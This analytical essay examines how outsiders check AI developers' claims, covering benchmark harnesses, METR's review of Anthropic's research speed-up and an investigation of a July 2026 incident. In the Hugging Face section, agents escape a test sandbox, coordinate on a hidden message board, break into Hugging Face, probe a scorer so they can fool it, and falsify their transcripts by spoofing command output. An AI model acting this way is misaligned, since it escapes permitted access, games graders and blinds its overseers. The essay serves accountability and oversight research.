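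OpenAI had argued for the change before Astra existed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. With the two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so this was a reasonable correction for anyone who wants to know what customers get.

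ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that a harness built for the benchmark was unacceptable, but that general settings open to all customers were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but said he could accept it if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

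At launch, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its results table put that figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness, but not that the other two had run without it. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures without a caveat.

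ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It argued that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now reports both scores with labels. Readers could see what the harness contributed because an outside body ran the model both ways and published every setting. Nobody outside OpenAI was able to do that for o3's first FrontierMath score.

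Other figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

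### METR's correction of March 2026

METR had done that six months earlier. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and noted the correction in the update log on its time-horizon page. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 20 March METR (2026) published an explanation with the old and new formulas and the effect on every model.

The error came from a term that penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the shorter tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and the estimated horizon is too long. For weak models, the estimate tended to be too short. METR made the penalty so small that it has no practical effect.

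The same post tested other defensible choices, mainly on Opus 4.6 because it was the model closest to the limit of the test. Its horizon was about 12 hours after the correction. Using only METR's private tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those public tasks. Allowing for errors in the human times lowered the horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of that figure.

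In one check, METR changed the records so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its recorded results had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

Most of the alternative methods gave shorter horizons for recent models, so METR's published figures for those models are more likely to be too long than too short. METR made no change to its method beyond the correction, because the alternative estimates mostly fell within the wide intervals it had already reported. Its June figure of 11.3 hours for Sol can therefore be compared with the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but not directly with horizons published before 3 March.

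## Anthropic's 2026 claim that AI had not yet doubled its research speed

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate. It also thought that the rate might have doubled by July, before Anthropic published its report. The evidence belonged to Anthropic, so METR could show readers only part of it. METR had been able to publish all three of its results for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had run those tests itself.

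### Why the threshold is a doubling

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic defines it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company at the threshold would make as much progress in one year as it made in two without AI. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal, even for the best-resourced hackers, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one).

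The danger is that better models speed up development of the next one, while safety testing takes as long as before. Suppose a company used to take 24 weeks to make a given improvement, and outside testing of each new model takes six weeks. Testing took up a quarter of that time, and would take up half if research doubled in speed.

A company that has sped up its research 1.97 times runs almost the same risk as one that has sped it up 2.03 times, but only the second has to have the safety measures in place. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report in February, so readers have to compare the thresholds before they compare the two reports on this risk.

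### What Anthropic told the public

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to show what the models could not do. That made the speed of research more important as evidence.

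Anthropic acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. But it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its research speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Rodriguez quotes the report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

The claim that AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's research speed fits a speed-up of 1.1 as well as one of 1.97, and outsiders had little else to go on. In June, Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents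 alone would have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with him, and his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

Even if Kwa was right, the company's research may not have doubled in speed, because researchers also wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent coding and half waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes about 56 days, making it 1.8 times as fast. Instant coding would only double the speed. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the public code figures whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

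### What METR saw behind the public wording

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the same section of the February report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

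METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and saw extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both findings can be true because an early-warning threshold should take effect before the danger is high, and faster research mainly raises the risk from models that do not exist yet.

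Anthropic's public wording and private data differed most on how close the company was to doubling its research speed. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private data, according to Rodriguez. The public statement was therefore accurate, but it did not disclose that the company's own figures put it 1.5% short of the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

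An estimate of 1.97 is also too uncertain to show whether a company's speed-up is above or below two. METR later put a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around a similar estimate. If the 1.97 estimate was about as uncertain, the chance that the true speed-up already exceeded two was a little under one half.

Anthropic's next two figures were lower. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

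| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private numbers, as METR ran them | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's benchmark trend, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment, October | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

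If research was speeding up steadily, the later figures should have been higher than the earlier ones. They were not, which suggests that the choice of models and method can change the result by several tenths, much more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR published its second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of code and headcount, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

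METR's most visible evidence is a trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as it had before.

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that the public has never used, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, a sceptic could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to make, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Because these models were never released, no outsider could have found this by testing Anthropic's products.

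METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they explained why it had lasted. The timing was also consistent with AI being a cause, because the trend steepened in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and seldom did research on its own.

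### How strong each kind of evidence is

The staff polls are the weakest evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

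METR had other reasons to distrust such answers. In its own survey of AI users, published in May, respondents reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). A person can finish many more tasks and still gain little if AI mostly helps with tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's lower estimate is more credible because METR refused to rely on the 12, which it could have used to argue for a dramatic speed-up.

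The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is also weak. METR reached it partly by ruling out other explanations, which overstates AI's share if METR missed or underestimated another cause. The timing suggests AI played a part, but other things also changed at Anthropic in late 2025.

The benchmark trend is stronger evidence because it rests on test scores instead of opinions. METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave a speed-up of around two, according to Rodriguez. But the trend has weaknesses that repeating the calculation does not remove.

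Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he put the speed-up at about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part Anthropic had let it publish. METR has seen the compute figures a reader would need to judge Ord's correction.

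The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that progress in that period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace before AI assistance, and its researchers were already using AI in 2025. If AI had made them 10% faster on average during the baseline period, a ratio of 1.9 would become about 2.1 relative to the pre-AI pace.

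Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares the company with its rivals instead of its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it after examining this question with public data.

The index covers only well-specified tasks, those that a computer program or a language model can grade. If AI has sped up messier work less, METR's figure overstates the real change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points but as a group believed that the rate of improvement had doubled.

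### What readers lose when the company redacts

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Readers can check whether METR's public argument is coherent and can test part of the benchmark trend. They cannot check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. They also cannot interpret the hidden evidence themselves, which is a serious loss because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. In the paroxetine dispute, the reanalysts published their coding, so critics could argue over whether a doctor's note described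 a suicidal act. Readers of METR's report can only decide how far to trust METR, which acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Redactions can also make the evidence for a doubling look weaker or stronger than it is, and readers can't be sure which. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Such cuts would mostly remove evidence of what was speeding up the research, so the private case for a doubling is probably stronger than the public one. Shlegeris and Mowshowitz both read the report this way, and METR has said that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its view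 several times. The redacted analysis could contain reasons for doubt that an outside expert would weigh more heavily than METR did.

METR reduced the harm from its omissions by including a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they would not if a developer said nothing about what it withheld.

Outsiders can also learn from Anthropic's reaction to METR's estimate. The company has seen all the evidence, and it had a motive to dispute the estimate because a higher speed-up would bring its safety commitments into effect sooner. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

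### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

McCandlish defended the redactions in the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

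The argument is reasonable for the training methods and compute figures. It is a weaker explanation for the wording of the August report, because a rival could not learn how to train a model from a ratio such as 1.97. Anthropic published a ratio of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. It could argue that the August figure would have revealed something about an unreleased model, but it could have written "close to 2, and possibly above it" and revealed hardly anything.

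Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions. He urged Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

There is a fair case for the August wording. Few experts expected a doubling at the time. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An estimate from one index of well-specified tasks is weak grounds for announcing that a company has crossed a threshold, especially when the company's other estimates were lower. Rounding 1.97 up to two would also have been a choice, and treating any figure below a threshold as short of it is at least consistent.

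Anthropic could also defend its claim by pointing to how the threshold is defined. The policy, as the LessWrong post quotes it, compares the present pace with the pace before AI assistance. The August report, by Benzinga's account, compares the present pace with how fast the work would go now without AI. The two comparisons give different results with METR's October figures. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it only about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). By the second comparison, "less than a factor of 2" was comfortably true.

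The problem with this defence is that Anthropic did not set out the alternatives for its readers. A reader who saw "less than a factor of 2" beside a rating of low risk would naturally assume some distance from the threshold, but the company's private numbers were very close to it. The uncertainty also counts against the wording, because Anthropic could not be sure that it was still below the threshold. An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the evidence is conclusive, so it would have been more useful to tell readers that the estimate was too close to call.

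Anthropic's position changed soon after METR published. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the filing for its stock market launch. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic states in its latest filing that it has now crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects of its next models. It had not announced what it would do in response, only that it was evaluating the implications.

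Investors, unlike readers of a safety report, may welcome a higher speed-up because Anthropic's core business plan, as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is to have AI build its successors. American law also makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, which gives them a reason to admit what they could leave vague in a voluntary safety report. None of this shows that Anthropic chose either wording for its effect. Three more months of progress, new models and METR's findings could each explain the change, and Anthropic has kept private the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart.

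## The Hugging Face incident: an investigation from logs the company supplied

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, hundreds of agents (copies of a model that work on a task alone, using software tools) escaped from their isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published the findings of an outside investigation.

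Readers of METR's study of Anthropic could see little of the evidence behind it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers explained in detail how they had checked their evidence, nearly all of which came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. They needed to know whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant and whether the records were accurate.

### What OpenAI allowed

The reviewers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between 29 July and 16 August (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

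OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was worth asking, although a positive answer would shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the reviewers concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

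The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal METR published the day before the agreement, which set out what a thorough investigation would need. The reviewers got about half of what METR proposed.

| What METR had proposed | What the reviewers got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the internal model that made up the rest |
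| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the terms excluded how the behaviour arose |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. The reviewers therefore could not replicate the incident, and their findings depend on the records.

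### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. During the reviewers' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board.

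OpenAI chose these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the names of the security flaws the agents exploited. This is a sensible way to find out how a break-in happened, but a poor way to measure how agents behaved. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, joined the attack. The share in the selected transcripts would almost certainly have been higher, and few would have come from agents that read about the attack and stayed out of it. The search was also limited to methods that OpenAI already knew about.

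On the second visit, the reviewers measured how many transcripts were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI later found six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the share at roughly 30% after allowing for messages that the search had missed.

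Before the second visit, the reviewers had told OpenAI that they could publish without broader data as long as they described the gap. OpenAI had chosen that option because collecting the data would take time. On 7 August the reviewers submitted a draft acknowledging that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to look at a fuller set.

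For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts using one simple rule, similar to one the reviewers had outlined. It took every transcript from the hacking test, dated 7 to 13 July and produced by either model, that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. That gave 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. This set partly overlapped with the first, and together they gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts.

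The new rule does not depend on whether an agent did anything wrong, so the reviewers could count the agents that joined the attack and those that did not. Readers can also see what the rule leaves out, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The change also affected the findings, because the reviewers discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

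### Testing whether the set was complete

OpenAI ran the search itself, so the reviewers still needed to check that no transcripts were missing. They could do so because two separate systems had recorded the same events. The message board was on the software server, and the transcripts came from the test system. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still be on the board.

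The reviewers first drew a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI agent then searched all the transcripts for where an agent wrote each message, and tried other methods if it found nothing. The reviewers sorted the results by how much the search had found.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
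| Found the agent, but a reset of its virtual computer had wiped that part of the transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

(The rows add up to 101. The reviewers' text gives 93, six and one, so one message probably appears in two rows.)

The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because some transcripts had gaps.

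For 99 successes in 100, an exact 95% interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate but slightly stronger than the sample supports. If the extra row means that only 98 messages had an author in the dataset, the interval starts at 93%. For the 93 messages with an exact match, it runs from 86% to 97%, which fits the reviewers' second figure. These intervals account only for chance in drawing the messages and assume that the AI agent matched messages to authors correctly.

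A sample of messages gives little information about agents that wrote few of them. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, or roughly 50 per agent. If 60 agents were missing from the transcripts and had written one message each, their messages would make up less than 0.1% of the total, and a sample of 100 would include at least one of those messages only about one time in eleven. The test is good evidence that the reviewers saw most of what was done by agents that posted often, but it could easily miss a few agents that rarely posted.

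The test also covers only one board. Agents had used other parts of the same server, including an earlier board that was active about five hours before the main one, and some had exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' messages on that server. The reviewers thought this was about right, but they had not checked it carefully.

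The reviewers used a second method to estimate how much activity the resets had wiped from the transcripts. This gave 7.5%, but they considered it too high and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI removed their reasons from the report, so readers cannot judge the adjustment directly. The message test offers some support for it, since two of the 100 messages fell in wiped periods, which is compatible with a true share between 0.2% and 7%.

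### Records that the agents had falsified

In the drug and car cases, reviewers worried that the developer had changed the data. Here the systems under investigation had themselves changed it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had solved its task in a forbidden way. (OpenAI had not set up such a check.) Many agents therefore worked together on ways to falsify their transcripts.

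On 9 July an agent found out how to insert false text before a command's real output. By 11 July agents could suppress the real output, and then replace the command itself, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows an agent asking the computer to print "REAL" and getting back "SPOOFTEST".

The reviewers used an AI model to search every transcript for such tampering and found clear evidence in at least 96, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because an earlier search for deception missed the falsified entries and this one missed a known case, the agent that founded the board.

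All the falsified entries the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. They are less likely to have missed any because agents had to take visible steps in the transcript before they could falsify anything, showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, and discussed their methods openly on the board. The reviewers also argued that tampering that erased its own traces would take much more skill than these tests, and that they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill. That argument is reasonable, but it would not hold if a few agents had quickly learned to erase their traces.

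The reviewers could not rule out that some agents had deleted entries. They saw many attempts and no successes, but a reset would erase the evidence of a success. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it the day before. The reviewers thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that period.

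OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says one problem of outside testing is that an evaluator may need assurance that what it receives from a model's owner is accurate. The message test gives some assurance about missing transcripts but less about missing passages, and it would not reveal anything OpenAI had deleted from both sets of records.

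The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the reviewers needed to work out who had influenced whom. They estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

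A record from outside OpenAI would be a stronger check. Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Comparing these line by line with the commands in the transcripts could reveal missing agents and falsified entries. The reviewers confirmed one point of agreement, that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July.

### An OpenAI model as the main reader

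Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the three reviewers, working ten hours a day for six days, could have read three or four transcripts of that length out of 1,300. The paroxetine team spent about 1,000 hours on its 93 case report forms, but reading all the transcripts that way would have taken decades.

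The reviewers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models they could use, do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. Sol listed the relevant entries in each transcript and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then summarised the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. The AI analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers did not have time to read all of it.

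The reviewers worried about relying on Sol because it made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second copy of Sol to check, the second copy's response suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk told a reporter that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

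The third worry was that Sol might lie. Copies of it had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that helped one another might encourage it to do the same. The reviewers caught no lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

They responded by adjusting their instructions to Sol, reading many board messages themselves, and checking passages that Sol had flagged. Checking flagged passages exposes false alarms. Sol flagged ten cases in which an agent had considered warning a human about the hacking, and only three to six turned out to be real. To estimate how many cases Sol missed, a reviewer has to read a random sample of the passages it didn't flag. If 50 such passages contained no example, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the rest did. The reviewers read some randomly chosen passages, but did not publish such an estimate.

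Their findings therefore differ in strength. The number of messages on the board comes mostly from simple pattern matching. The number of attackers depends on Sol's classifications, but an attack on a named company is fairly easy to recognise. The most reassuring finding, that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, is the weakest, because it depends on Sol noticing deception by agents it tended to excuse. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they too relied partly on automated searches.

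A model from another developer might not have had Sol's sympathies, but OpenAI could reasonably have objected to sending confidential records to a competitor. Reviewers could avoid this problem by running a model with downloadable weights on the computers of the company under review.

### Where OpenAI's report differs

OpenAI had the reviewers' drafts while writing its report, but the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two reports agree that the internal model did most of the damage and that impossible tasks helped trigger the incident. They differ on two important points.

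| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Did the agents manage to alter the records? | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries |
| Did they try to deceive humans? | Little evidence | Rare and weak signs |

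The reviewers' explanation of the motive is more convincing than OpenAI's. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, so most had little need to steal answers. They still expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, and their reasoning about Hugging Face was often about the scorer. OpenAI's explanation fits some of the early activity better, since on 8 July agents were asking on the board for material about the test exercises. The motive matters because an agent that studies the scorer to fool it threatens automated testing in general.

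The disagreement about the records is harder to settle. OpenAI may have meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, and the reviewers never saw one of those succeed either. Or its own logs may differ from the transcripts it handed over. But the reviewers had reported the falsified entries in the draft they sent on 19 August, a week before publication, and OpenAI's report does not explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters for OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat, which relies heavily on software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions.

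OpenAI's report covers events from April onwards, including break-ins to its own systems that the reviewers' terms excluded. OpenAI admits that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised there was no need to stop it. No outsider has verified this account, but a company has little reason to invent a mistake of its own. OpenAI's more favourable claims need more scrutiny. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that its usual product safeguards can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. The monitoring claim may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident.

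Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents and the actual messages they exchanged. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and had reflected little on its own decisions. He found the reviewers' report far more revealing.

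### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argued that an investigation is not independent if the company under review chooses the dates, has a say in the questions and can remove non-public information from the report. They objected most strongly to the scope. The agents had also taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems, which no outsider examined. The review also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, although several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Critics also pointed out that the reviewers' access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

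The reviewers acknowledged this last pressure. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after an incident. They admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but stood by their conclusions. Such pressure would tend to soften a report, so readers can trust its unflattering findings, such as the falsified records, more than its praise. For example, a wish for future access could have encouraged the reviewers to call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

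In OpenAI's defence, it seems to have given these reviewers wider access to the raw records of an AI incident than any outsiders had before. It let them in while it was still investigating, and gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which AI companies normally keep private. It invited them back twice, and by the third visit had raised the limit on how much text they could process tenfold.

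METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss was much narrower. METR (2025) worked within guidelines that OpenAI had set and needed the company's approval to publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact non-public information but had no general right to approve the findings. OpenAI also supplied data showing that its first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, which a company trying to control the outcome would have had good reason to withhold.

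## The access agreements of 2026: what reviewers may see and publish

AI companies give reviewers access on terms that differ from one review to the next, and these terms changed quickly in the year to November 2026. Some cover which records, models and staff a reviewer can see. Others cover what the reviewer can publish, including whether the company can block the text, cut passages from it, or forbid the reviewer to mention the cuts. Readers need to know both to judge how far to trust a favourable review.

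### What METR saw of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion. For the review, METR read the full report and an internal critique of it and discussed both with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, but ran no new tests.

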